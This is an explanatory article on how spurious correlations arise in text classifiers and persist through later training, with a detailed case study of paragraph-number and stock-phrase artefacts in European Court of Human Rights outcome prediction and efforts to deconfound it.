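# Spurious correlations in text classifiers: how they persist over time and resist removal, with the case of court judgments

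## Spurious correlations in text classifiers, and why later training may leave them in place

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list. Spam filters are a familiar example. Hospitals use classifiers to sort clinical notes, and researchers in legal judgment prediction train them to classify the outcome of a court case (for example, "claim upheld" or "claim dismissed") from a text about the case. Nearly all text classifiers learn from examples. A developer collects labeled texts, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

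A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. It can be a stock phrase, a paragraph number in a human rights judgment, or the hospital that a clinical note came from. A classifier that relies on such a feature may score very well on test texts from the same collection, because the feature predicts the label there too. Its accuracy can fall on a different collection, where the feature may no longer predict the label. Whether a feature has a proper bearing on the label is a judgement about the task that statistics alone can't settle.

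Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, describe the standard training rule, which is to choose the classifier f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). Here xᵢ is a text, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output moves away from the label. The rule doesn't distinguish good reasons for a label from bad ones, so the classifier can use any property of the text that lowers the average loss.

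### Where spurious features come from

A spurious correlation can come from a confounder, a variable that influences both the text and the label. Suppose one court registry handles mostly debt claims, which claimants usually win, and prints its address at the head of every judgment. The address then predicts a win for the claimant. A document's provenance, such as the hospital, department or court it came from, is often a confounder in this way.

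In outcome leakage, the input contains wording that exists only because somebody already knew the outcome. If a judgment includes a passage on how much compensation the respondent must pay, for example, a classifier can easily "predict" that the claim succeeded, since no judge writes that passage after dismissing the claim. Grunenwald and colleagues use the broader term "label-generated feature" for anything in the text that the label produces.

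Selection and chance can give a collection of judgments correlations that are absent from the court's full caseload. If a series of law reports prints every successful appeal, but prints unsuccessful ones only when they raise a constitutional point, constitutional vocabulary will predict failure in the printed collection. Correlations also arise by chance. In a collection with equal numbers of wins and losses, a word that is unrelated to the result and occurs in ten judgments has a 2/1024 probability of occurring only in wins or only in losses. Among 10,000 such words, about twenty will look like perfect predictors.

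A dataset artefact is a spurious feature that arises from how people wrote, selected or labelled the data. The printed-appeals example is clearly one. The registry's address is less clear-cut, because the link between that court and debt claims exists independently of any dataset and will appear again in new data from the same court.

Grunenwald and colleagues measured how much damage this can do by planting each type of feature in three text collections. They trained only a linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that they left unchanged. For the label-generated version, they inserted a token tied to the class before words like "the" and "of". The token agreed with the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, but always disagreed in the final test. On book reviews, where the task was to tell helpful from unhelpful, a classifier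 trained in the ordinary way was 81.4% accurate while the token still predicted the label and 11.7% accurate once it reversed. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the classifier must have been following the token in most of the reviews. Accuracy on the same reviews fell from 86.9% to 50.1% with a planted confounder and from 84.3% to 54.4% with biased selection. An inserted token is a much cleaner signal than most of what occurs in real prose, and a complete reversal is a harsh test, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to typical results.

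Fully trained language models pick up naturally occurring cues as well. *UNMASK* (2026) examines BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used pretrained models, on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In 88.5% of training examples, the two sentences shared more than two words. Removing this overlap lowered the probability of the "implies" label by about 15 percentage points on average. Negation in the second sentence pushed predictions towards "contradicts".

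Accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on a spurious correlation. If 95% of the texts containing a certain phrase are positive, a classifier that labels all of them positive is right on 95% of them but wrong on every negative one. Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure because it is the accuracy on the combination of label and attribute that the model classifies worst. Here that group is the negative texts with the phrase, and the accuracy is zero. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of texts assigned to a class that belong to it) and recall (the share of the class's texts that the model finds). It helps reveal poor performance on a rare class, but it doesn't separately measure performance on the texts within a class that lack the usual cue.

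### Why training favours the easy feature

A model can rely on a spurious feature even when another feature predicts the label better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, measured as the share of examples in which the feature's sign matches the label's. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They built artificial datasets with a "core" feature of predictivity 0.9 and a "shortcut" feature that was less predictive but more available, for instance because it had a larger amplitude in the input. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available, nonlinear networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so to a greater degree.

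In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a five-layer network could use either an easy feature, which a linear model can read from the input, or a hard one, which required combining several inputs. The network favoured the easy feature even when its predictivity was only 0.8, compared with 0.9 for the hard one.

Availability is the weaker of the two concepts because, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) points out, it has no single mathematical definition. Researchers have proposed several proxies, including low frequency and how well a linear probe can decode the feature before training. The intuition is still fairly safe for text, because a fixed phrase is one pattern in one place, while the legal merit of a claim is spread over pages of facts and argument.

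Once a classifier has learned the easy feature, most texts that contain it do less to train the harder features. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the classifier's remaining error on the examples where that weight is active. For a logistic classifier, which outputs a probability, the error on a text is the probability minus the label (0 or 1). At the start, every output is 0.5, so every error has size 0.5. Once a phrase alone produces an output of 0.95, the error on a positive text that contains the phrase has size only 0.05, and the text changes the weight of any harder feature in it by a tenth as much as at the start. Negative texts with the phrase have errors of 0.95 and push the weights strongly in the other direction, but only five in every hundred texts with the phrase are negative.

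*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, in an analysis where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved that, for two interacting features in very wide networks, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In its toy example, two classes of points in a plane are shifted slightly so that one axis alone is enough to separate them. After the shift, a network with 500 hidden units did not use the other axis. Longer training, weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) and dropout (random silencing of units during training) did not change this.

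Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the easy feature can keep its lead even if training runs to the end. In their analysis of linear networks, the error along each direction in the data shrinks at its own exponential rate, and it shrinks fastest along the directions of the largest clusters, whose examples share the shortcut. Those directions still have more influence on the output after convergence. *Gradient Starvation* had proposed penalizing the size of the network's outputs as a remedy, but Lim and colleagues show that the preference for the shortcut can survive this penalty.

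The theory is less settled for linear models, which matters because classifiers built on simple word counts are often linear. Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively unbiased, but their proof assumes that examples vary little around their averages. Lim and colleagues dropped that assumption and found a bias towards the larger cluster. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression where the label depends only on the core features, plus noise. With enough data, the fitted model learns no spurious correlation on average unless training includes a ridge penalty on large weights, the regression counterpart of weight decay. The penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature still grows with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data from the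 same source would therefore choose one that increases this reliance.

Classifiers rely more on a spurious feature when the true signal is weak. As Grunenwald and colleagues corrupted more of the training labels, models given ordinary training relied more on the planted feature. They saw a similar pattern in real biographies, where the task was to tell two professions apart and gender matched profession in training but not in the test. Accuracy averaged 28.3% for the five pairs of professions closest in meaning, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4% for the five most distant. Court outcomes are hard to predict from the facts of a case, so legal classifiers are probably among the more vulnerable, though this is an inference because none of these datasets contains judgments.

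### Streams and forgetting

Courts keep deciding cases, so a classifier trained on last year's judgments soon has to be updated with this year's. A stream is data that arrive in successive periods and that a developer uses, in order, to update a classifier. Continual learning is the study of how to update a model on a stream without losing what it learned earlier. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version, in which a model learns a sequence of tasks, each with its own data, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks.

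The main concern in this field is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training changes weights that earlier tasks depended on and performance on those tasks collapses. There is a trade-off between stability, which is how well a model keeps earlier learning, and plasticity, which is how readily it takes up new learning. Researchers usually compare methods with joint training, an ideal in which the model trains on all the data at once from the start. Cumulative training is a compromise that keeps training the same model from period to period, adding each new period's data to the old.

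*FIRE* (2026) sorts the methods against forgetting into three families:

- Penalties on change discourage the model from moving weights that mattered for earlier data.
- Replay stores some old examples and mixes them into the new training.
- Separate parameters reserve different parts of the network for different tasks.

All three treat earlier learning as worth protecting, but a spurious feature is better forgotten. Lesort (2022) makes this point about images in *Continual Feature Selection*. If a model solved an early task with a bad feature, its loss on that task may have to rise for a while before it can find a better solution. Lesort also describes "local" spurious features, which predict the label within one task but fail over the whole sequence. For example, if all the cars in the first batch are red and all the bikes are white, colour predicts the label perfectly in that batch but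 may not in the next.

### One phrase in a later period

A classifier with one input, x, and one weight, w, shows what later training does to such a feature. The input is 1 if a text contains a certain phrase and 0 otherwise. With no intercept (constant term), the predicted probability of a positive label is σ(wx) = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). For texts without the phrase, this is one half whatever the value of w, so only texts with the phrase affect w.

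In the first period, 95% of the texts with the phrase are positive. The average loss is lowest where σ(w) = 0.95, which gives w = ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94.

For a second period, let q be the share of texts that contain the phrase, and r the share of those that are positive. The gradient, which is the slope of the average loss as w changes, is q(σ(w) − r). Each full-batch step uses every text in the period and subtracts the learning rate times this gradient from w.

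If the phrase is absent, q is zero, so the gradient is zero and the weight stays at 2.94 however long training continues. Measuring the classifier's accuracy in the second period won't reveal this, because no text there contains the phrase. If the phrase returns in a third period with no relation to the outcome, the classifier will give each text that contains it a 95% chance of being positive, and half of those predictions will be wrong.

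If the phrase is still as predictive as before, r is 0.95. The gradient is again zero, this time because the output already matches the data, so training leaves the weight unchanged. If the weight were set to zero by hand, further training would push it back up to 2.94.

In the remaining case, the phrase is present but uninformative, with r at one half. Training then moves the weight towards zero, but slowly. With the phrase in 10% of texts and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step reduces the weight by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45, or 0.0045. After 100 steps the weight is still about 2.51, and the output for a text with the phrase is 92%. The weight takes about 840 steps to fall to 0.5, and even then the output is 62%, when the correct probability is 50%. Treating the steps as continuous gives their number as (4/ηq) × ln[sinh(w₀/2)/sinh(w₁/2)], where η is the learning rate and w₀ and w₁ are the starting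 and final weights. The number is inversely proportional to q, so a phrase in 1% of texts would need about 8,400 steps. A brief update on each new year's judgments could involve far fewer.

Training corrects the weight faster when the correlation reverses than when it disappears. If only 5% of the texts with the phrase are positive in the second period, the weight reaches 0.5 after about 320 steps.

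This seems to conflict with *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013), which states that a model with a convex objective (a bowl-shaped loss) ends the second task in the same place wherever it started, and so forgets the first task completely. The one-phrase classifier has a convex loss, and in the uninformative case it does behave that way, given enough steps. But when the phrase is absent, the loss is flat in w, so every value of w is equally good and the starting point decides the result. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) gives a formal counterpart to this second case, in which a linear model trained on two tasks whose inputs lie in orthogonal subspaces (they share no direction) does not forget the first task at all.

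### What changes in real networks

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, derive the same cases for a model that holds many features in a smaller number of dimensions. The update to a feature depends on how often it is active alongside the others in the new task, how much the output relies on them, and how well the feature predicts the new labels. Features absent from the new task get no gradient. Training preserves features that the new task uses in the same way and weakens those that are active but uninformative. Forgetting is most severe when a feature's contribution changes sign, so this would be the most favorable case for removing a spurious feature.

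Weight decay shrinks a phrase's weight even when the phrase is absent from the training data. If a developer turns on weight decay with a coefficient of 0.01 at the start of the example's second period, the weight loses 0.1% of its value at each step and reaches 0.5 after about 1,770 steps. Decay therefore slowly fades an unused feature, although Bombari and Mondelli's result suggests that a similar penalty can encourage reliance on a spurious feature in the first place.

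Training on texts that don't contain a phrase can still change what a neural network has learned about it, because the network represents the phrase as a pattern of activity that overlaps with the patterns for other phrases. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) shows that, in a model with fixed features and a trainable output layer, new training changes predictions on old inputs only if the old and new representations overlap. In Masip and colleagues' experiments, however, deeper networks forgot something even when the tasks had no active features in common. Overlap could also preserve a spurious feature, if related phrases that overlap with it continue to predict the label.

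*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) stresses that a drop in performance need not mean that a model has lost what it learned. A different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can bring back abilities that seemed lost. Similarly, a classifier could retain what it learned about a spurious feature after the feature stops showing up in its predictions, so a decline in the feature's influence does not establish that it has been removed.

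Methods meant to prevent forgetting can also preserve the weight on a spurious feature. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) gives the usual penalty on change as each weight's importance ω times the squared distance from its old value. If we add that penalty to the one-phrase example with ω = 0.05, in the period where the phrase is uninformative, the weight now settles at about 2.52 and stays there. Lesort argues that this will happen generally, because the standard measures of importance give high scores to weights that carry spurious features.

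Replay has a milder effect. If old and new texts containing the phrase are mixed in equal numbers, 72.5% of them are positive, so the weight ends at ln(0.725/0.275), or 0.97. Lesort favours replay for spurious features because a cue that predicts the label in one period may fail in examples from another. That seems right but incomplete, since the stored examples also bring the old correlation into every later period, and here they keep the weight well above zero.

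In *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, Gu and Shi (2025) suspect that both kinds of method entrench shortcuts, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They trained image classifiers first on pictures without a planted cue, then on new classes, two of which carried a magenta patch. Because the patch appeared only in the second phase, the experiment could not show an old shortcut carrying over. The patch also lowered the continually trained models' scores. One replay method scored 60.1% with the patch visible and 67.6% with it masked.

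### Persistence in the data and persistence in the model

A classifier may still rely on a phrase years later for either of two reasons. With persistence in the data, the correlation recurs because the registry still prints its address and still hears debt claims. With persistence in the model, the correlation is gone from the new data, but the classifier still relies on the phrase because later training either did not push the phrase's weight to change or ended before it had changed enough. Persistence in the model is a form of bias transfer, the general term for the effect of a spurious correlation in one task or period on predictions for another.

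Accuracy over time doesn't show whether the later data still contain the correlation or the model's reliance on the phrase is left over from earlier training. To find out, a tester can train a new model from scratch on the later period alone and test both models on texts with and without the phrase. If the new model also relies on the phrase, the later data still contain the correlation. If only the model with earlier training does, the reliance is left over. When the phrase no longer appears in the later period, the tester has to insert it into texts by hand, because the ordinary test set will never trigger the reliance.

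Spurious correlations probably often persist in both the data and the model. Suppose the share of positive texts among those containing the phrase falls from 95% to 70%. A one-phrase classifier trained from scratch on the new data would reach a weight of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, while one carried over from the old data would start at 2.94 and gradually fall. The correlation still in the data accounts for 0.85 of the carried-over classifier's weight, and any excess is left from its earlier training.

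The remedy depends on whether a spurious correlation persists only in the model or also in recent data. Deconfounding covers any method meant to stop a classifier from relying on confounders or other spurious features. Unlearning here means ending a trained model's reliance on a feature, though elsewhere the word often refers to deleting the influence of particular training records. Retraining from scratch on recent data removes correlations that persisted only in the model, but not those that the recent data still contain. A developer who unlearns a feature of the latter kind and then resumes ordinary training on the stream should expect the model's reliance on it to return.

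## European Court of Human Rights cases: paragraph numbers, stock phrases and respondent states

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Researchers in legal judgment prediction often use its cases because the Court publishes them in large numbers, with a clear result and a regular layout. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that a neural network trained on these cases relied heavily on parts of that layout, namely paragraph numbers and a stock opening sentence. They then tried to correct this reliance with the help of a legal expert.

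### How rejected applications became "non-violations"

Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras collected the data for *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (2019), taking about 11,500 cases from the Court's public database, HUDOC. The input was the facts section of each case. The label was "violation" if the Court had found a breach of at least one article of the Convention, and "non-violation" otherwise. Almost exactly half of the 7,100 training cases were labelled "violation".

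"Otherwise" covers two different results. The Court may examine a complaint and conclude that the state did not breach the Convention. Or it may declare the application inadmissible, for instance because the applicant missed the deadline or had not first gone through the national courts, and then it never decides whether there was a breach. Santosh and colleagues counted 2,608 inadmissible applications among the 3,549 "non-violations" in the training data. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) recounted and found 2,612, along with violations that the original keyword search had missed. Only 652 of the 3,549 were findings of no violation.

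The Court writes up the two kinds of result differently. A judgment on an admissible application begins with a section on procedure, which says who the applicant is and who represents them. This section uses up the first few paragraph numbers, and the facts section continues the count. In an inadmissible case, the facts section itself usually opens with the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, and its numbering starts near 1. Because the dataset contains only the facts sections, this difference in layout became a difference between the labels. The first paragraph number averaged 6.1 in violation cases and 1.8 in non-violation cases. The word "represented" occurred in 17% of violation cases and 68% of non-violation cases. (At one point the study's prose links the word to the positive class, but its own counts point the other way.)

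Given these percentages, a crude classifier that outputs "non-violation" whenever a text contains "represented", and "violation" otherwise, would be right on about 75% of the training cases.

This is a dataset artefact because it depends on the choice to label inadmissible applications the same as genuine non-violations and to remove the procedure section. It also partly resembles outcome leakage, because the document's layout depends on how the Court disposed of the application. But the formulaic sentence doesn't state the result, unlike the telltale phrases in UK Employment Tribunal decisions.

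### What happened without the paragraph numbers

Santosh and colleagues' baseline network divides a long facts section into packets of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). LegalBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal text, encodes each packet, and further layers combine the encodings into one vector for the case. A small classifier makes a prediction from this vector. The baseline scored 81.23 macro-F1 on the test cases.

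They then deleted the paragraph numbers from the test texts and tested the network again without retraining it. It scored 51.16. Chalkidis and colleagues had reported 49.1 for random guessing on the same test set, so the network had lost nearly all its advantage over guessing. Some of the drop may be because the network was never trained on texts without paragraph numbers. But paragraph numbers are not evidence of whether a state mistreated someone, and the score of a classifier that relied mainly on the facts should have fallen far less.

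A new network, trained from the start on texts without paragraph numbers, scored 82.67. It may have relied on the stock opening rather than the facts, because that sentence was still in its training texts and identifies many of the same inadmissible applications. When Santosh and colleagues inserted "represented" into the facts of a violation case, trained networks switched their prediction to "non-violation". These flips show that the weakness exists, but the study doesn't report how often they occur.

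The scores of 51.16 and 82.67 measure different things. Deleting a feature only at test time shows how much a trained model depends on it, while deleting it before training shows how well a new model can do with the remaining features, which may include another spurious one.

Chalkidis and colleagues had used the second kind of test in 2019 to look for bias. They replaced the names of people and places with tags such as "LOCATION", then trained and tested their models on the masked texts. Macro-F1 fell from 82.0 to 80.1 for their best network and by less than a point for three other models. Those small drops don't show that the original models ignored names, since the retrained models could have used other features of the text. The masking also left the word "represented" in the texts.

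### How far inadmissibility alone can carry a classifier

Namazov and colleagues count 1,974 violations and 1,024 non-violations in the test set of 2,998 cases, and 631 of the non-violations are inadmissible applications. A classifier that recognised every inadmissible application and labelled everything else a violation would classify 2,605 cases correctly, or about 87%, without any knowledge of human rights law.

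- For "violation", its recall is 100% and its precision is 1,974/2,367, or 83.4%, which gives an F1 of 90.9.
- For "non-violation", its precision is 100% and its recall is 631/1,024, or 61.6%, which gives an F1 of 76.3.

This classifier's macro-F1 would be 83.6, higher than that of any network in either study, although it never correctly identifies a case in which the Court examined a complaint and found no breach. Its average precision and recall would be 91.7 and 80.8, close to the 90.4 and 79.3 of the best network in the 2019 study. Other mixtures of errors could produce similar averages, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the network had learned only to spot inadmissible applications. But a score in the low eighties on this test is not evidence that a classifier can judge the merits of a complaint.

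Genuine non-violations are very hard for these models to predict. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, trained LegalBERT on a later collection of cases to predict, for each article, whether the applicant had invoked it and whether the Court had found a violation. When the applicant had invoked an article but the Court had found no violation, the model was right only 10% of the time.

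### Why a test on later cases did not reveal the problem

Chalkidis and colleagues used cases from 1959 to 2013 for training and development and cases from 2014 to 2018 for testing. A split by date is usually a stricter test than a random split. As in real use, the classifier is applied only to cases newer than its training data, so a change in the law or the caseload can lower its score.

Testing on later cases did not expose the artefact here because it was present in both periods. Inadmissible applications made up 74% of the "non-violations" in the training set and still 62% in the test set. The baseline's high score on the later cases also implies that the Court still laid out its documents in much the same way. A developer who saw only that score could have taken it as proof that the classifier's legal knowledge held up over time.

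This persistence is in the data, because the spurious correlation recurred in the new cases. Santosh and colleagues trained each network once, so their results can't show whether a network would have kept relying on the paragraph numbers after the correlation ended. Their test set with the numbers deleted is their closest equivalent to a later period with a new document format, and the classifier failed on it immediately. If someone had updated the classifier every year on cases in the old format, those cases would presumably have kept reinforcing the same cues. This is an inference from how gradient descent works, since none of these researchers trained a model on a stream of data.

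LexGLUE, a newer set of legal benchmarks from 2022, includes 11,000 cases from the Court, all but a handful of them admissible. In *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed the sequence number at the front of the facts and found that more than 99% of predictions stayed the same for LegalBERT and three similar models. This result fits the explanation that paragraph numbers mattered in the older dataset because they separated inadmissible applications from the rest, although the change was milder than deleting every paragraph number.

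### Choosing what the network should ignore

Paragraph numbers are easy to delete once someone has noticed them. Santosh and colleagues wanted a procedure for finding less obvious cues, so they started with a model simple enough for a person to inspect.

They trained decision trees to predict the outcome from single words. Each tree applied at most three yes-or-no tests in a row, such as whether "represented" occurs. They noted the words in the tree, removed them from the data, trained another tree and repeated the process. Each round revealed strong predictors that the words removed earlier had overshadowed. Before any words were removed, a tree using single words came close to the neural networks in macro-F1 on the binary task.

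Rare words can look highly predictive by chance, so the researchers filtered the list with a score called local mutual information:

LMI(t, y) = p(t, y) × log[p(t | y) / p(t)]

Here t is a word and y is a label. The logarithm measures how much more often the word occurs with that label than overall, and p(t, y) gives more weight to common combinations. A word that occurs in only three cases, all non-violations, gets a large logarithm but very little weight.

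An expert on the Court, who co-wrote the study, then classified the remaining words as legally relevant or spurious. For the binary task, she marked "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph" as spurious. Several of these plainly belong to the stock opening about the applicant's nationality and lawyer. Sorting a short list takes much less of an expert's time than annotating thousands of judgments.

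The sorting is harder to defend on the LexGLUE tasks. The expert counted a word as relevant if, by itself, it could enter into legal reasoning. Under this rule, she marked "detained" as spurious in the task of predicting which articles an applicant had invoked, even though Article 5 of the Convention protects people against unlawful detention. In another task she marked "religious" as spurious because she considered "freedom" the legally relevant word in "religious freedom". A classifier that must ignore such words may miss facts that a lawyer would want it to use.

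Santosh and colleagues added two attributes that are not words: the length of the facts section and the respondent state, meaning the government the applicant complains about. The facts section averaged 55 sentences in violation cases and 35 in non-violation cases. The mix of states also differed between the two labels, but a judge should not find a violation merely because a particular government is the defendant.

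That principle is sound, but it applies less clearly to the respondent state than to a paragraph number. States differ in their laws, prisons and courts, and prison overcrowding is described in the study as a pattern specific to certain countries. Suppressing information about the state may therefore also suppress relevant facts that are common there. Consistent with this concern, the network with only the respondent state suppressed had the lowest macro-F1 of all the versions on three of the study's four tasks, although the gaps were small.

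In *FairLex*, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) studied fairness by testing whether classifiers performed equally well on cases against Central and Eastern European states and cases against other states. They also compared several training methods meant to narrow such gaps, including an adversarial one, across four legal datasets. None of the methods narrowed the gaps consistently. However, equal performance is a different goal from ignoring the state, because a classifier that doesn't use the state's identity could still make more mistakes on one group if that group's cases are harder.

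### Training with reversed gradients

Santosh and colleagues used adversarial training to suppress the chosen attributes. In this method, parts of a network are trained towards opposing goals. Their encoder F turns a text x into a vector F(x), and a classifier C predicts the outcome from that vector. Each discriminator Dₖ is trained to predict one unwanted attribute from the same vector: the respondent state, the length of the text or the presence of the listed words.

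The discriminators train to minimise their own prediction error:

Σₖ L(Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ)

The encoder and the classifier train to minimise a different quantity:

L(C(F(x)), y꜀) − Σₖ λₖ L(Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ)

L is the loss, y꜀ is the true outcome, and yₖ is the true value of attribute k. The first term in the second formula rewards correct predictions of the outcome. The second term is subtracted, so the encoder does better when the discriminators do worse. λₖ is the weight given to attribute k. If it is zero, discriminator k has no effect on the encoder. If it is high, the encoder may discard useful information to make that discriminator's predictions worse.

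A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and a discriminator makes it possible to train everything together. The layer passes each text's vector to the discriminator unchanged, but multiplies the error signal by −λ on its way back to the encoder. Training therefore adjusts the discriminator's weights to improve its predictions and the encoder's weights to make those predictions worse.

The two goals conflict on this dataset. "Represented" occurs in about 42% of the training cases, so a discriminator that learns nothing from the vector can at best output 0.42 every time, for an average loss of 0.68 (with natural logarithms). If the vector reveals the outcome label perfectly, the discriminator can use the label to lower its loss to 0.54, because the word occurs in 68% of non-violation cases and 17% of violation cases. The encoder therefore can't represent these labels perfectly and also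 hide every trace of the word. The λ values set a compromise between the two goals. Even if the discriminator fails in training, the vector may still contain the attribute.

### Did the corrections improve the reasons?

Santosh and colleagues compared the paragraphs that most influenced each prediction with those a legal expert considered relevant, known as rationales. They did this because a drop in the discriminators' accuracy would not have shown that the classifier now used better evidence.

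The researchers measured influence with integrated gradients, a technique that changes a neutral input step by step into the real text and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. They combined the token scores into a score for each paragraph, adjusting for length. If the expert had marked five paragraphs as relevant, they calculated what share of the network's five highest-scoring paragraphs the expert had also marked.

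The results on the test set of the binary task were as follows. Every corrected version also had its paragraph numbers removed.

| Version | Agreement with expert (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of paragraphs | 28.22 | – |
| Baseline | 29.73 | 81.23 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 31.53 | 82.67 |
| Respondent state suppressed | 33.37 | 81.22 |
| Length suppressed | 33.58 | 81.99 |
| Listed words suppressed | 33.77 | 82.00 |
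| All three suppressed | 34.48 | 81.53 |

The baseline's agreement with the expert was hardly better than chance, even though its macro-F1 was above 81. All the corrections together raised agreement by less than five points. Even after these corrections, about two-thirds of the paragraphs that most influenced the network were ones the expert had not marked.

On LexGLUE, the researchers trained networks to predict which articles the applicant had invoked, which articles the Court found violated, and which it found violated when the network was also given the invoked articles. The version with all the corrections had the highest agreement on every task, but its agreement was always below 46%.

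The evidence for each gain is thin. The binary task had expert rationales for only 25 test cases and 25 validation cases, and the LexGLUE tasks shared one set of 50 cases. Comparing the full set of corrections with the removal of paragraph numbers alone gave p-values of 0.013 on the binary test cases, 0.164 on the validation cases, and 0.031, 0.008 and 0.071 on the LexGLUE tasks. If the usual threshold of 0.05 is divided by five to allow for five comparisons, only the result with a p-value of 0.008 is significant.

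The same expert chose the spurious words and marked the relevant paragraphs for the binary task, so the two may not be independent. Suppressing the vocabulary of a stock opening that she would never mark could raise agreement with her markings even if the network's attention moved to another paragraph at random. The LexGLUE results are better evidence because their rationales came from an earlier project. The expert also rated highlighted texts from 40 cases on a scale from −2 to 2, without knowing which version had produced them. Her average rating rose from 0.150 to 0.550 for whether the highlighted words were sufficient for the prediction, and from 0.475 to 0.625 for freedom from irrelevant words.

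Santosh and colleagues take the small effect on prediction scores as a sign that deconfounding need not reduce accuracy much, and on one LexGLUE task macro-F1 even rose from 68.23 to 69.26. On the binary task, however, the stable score may mean that the network still relied on the layout. Inadmissible applications were still labelled "non-violation", and recognising them is enough by itself to reach a macro-F1 of up to 83.6. If the network had stopped using the layout to recognise them, its score would probably have fallen much more, unless it could recognise them from the facts of the complaint. Santosh and colleagues don't report whether inserting "represented" still flips the predictions of the fully corrected network, which would have been a more direct test than agreement with an expert.

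The researchers suspected that their corrected networks had come to rely on other spurious features that the procedure couldn't find. Decision trees built on single words can't detect cues in word order or layout, and people found the paragraph numbers by examining the data. Even when the trees pick out the right word, an expert has to recognise it as an artefact. When the task was to predict which articles the applicant had invoked, removing predictive words barely weakened the trees, because other words on the same topic could always replace them.

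For this artefact, fixing the labels is more dependable. Namazov and colleagues built a new dataset that excludes inadmissible applications and contains 15,221 violations and 1,573 genuine non-violations. On a balanced subset with 1,573 of each, LegalBERT reached an F1 of 0.77. The facts sections therefore contain some signal beyond admissibility, but we can't tell from this score how much of it is legally relevant.

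### How well later classifiers match lawyers' reasons

An agreement score below 50% looks less bad given how often experts disagree with each other. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two specialists in human rights law to mark the relevant words in 40 cases, separately for each article the applicant had invoked. Their average agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least when the Court's database had left out an allegation that appeared in the judgment, and they agreed less on Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which has many separate parts.

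So no classifier should be expected to match one expert's selection completely. Still, the models agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with each other. The models' kappas were about 0.12 with one expert and 0.09 with the other. Xu and colleagues also gave some models the text of the relevant Convention article. This raised micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all articles, from about 66 to 74, but barely changed agreement with the experts.

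Judges often cite particular paragraphs of the facts in their reasoning, which provides another standard for checking what a model relies on. Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared those citations with the paragraphs that mattered most to their model. The correlations were close to zero for every outcome they tested, between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value. They also tried to erase legal concepts from the model's internal representation and found no statistically significant loss of performance. But this test could have missed a real effect, because only a limited number of cases had the necessary annotations and the largest drop was 0.26 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1.

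Namazov and colleagues had a lawyer judge the passages that two automatic methods picked out as the model's reasons. The lawyer assessed whether the passages supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient for one. The passages failed both tests in seven of ten cases with one method and in nine of ten with the other. Many passages were fragments without a verb or a subject.

In one published example, *Malayevy v. Russia*, more than half of the 25 fragments include what appear to be paragraph numbers, such as "the city . 6 . on an". The classifier had trained on data without inadmissible applications, so the earlier explanation doesn't apply. The numbers may still have carried some signal, or the extraction method may tend to select the beginnings of paragraphs. Santosh and colleagues had also noticed high scores at the beginnings of sentences, and thought that their network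 might be counting sentences to estimate length.

A similar doubt applies to Chen and colleagues' finding that the words most important to LegalBERT were mainly punctuation marks and function words like "the" and "of". They counted how often each word was among the 5% most important in each text. Very common words will tend to top such a count even if the model gives them no special weight.

Large language models have made the explanations more readable, but it is still unclear whether they are the right ones. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases and asked for a prediction and an analysis. Law students compared its analyses of 22 cases with the Court's. The model almost always went through the required legal steps, but the researchers judged the content shallow. With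 no guidance on how to reason, it predicted 82% of the outcomes correctly. With an expert's instructions, its analyses were fuller, and it predicted 77% correctly, a difference of one case. Answering "violation" every time would also have scored 77%.

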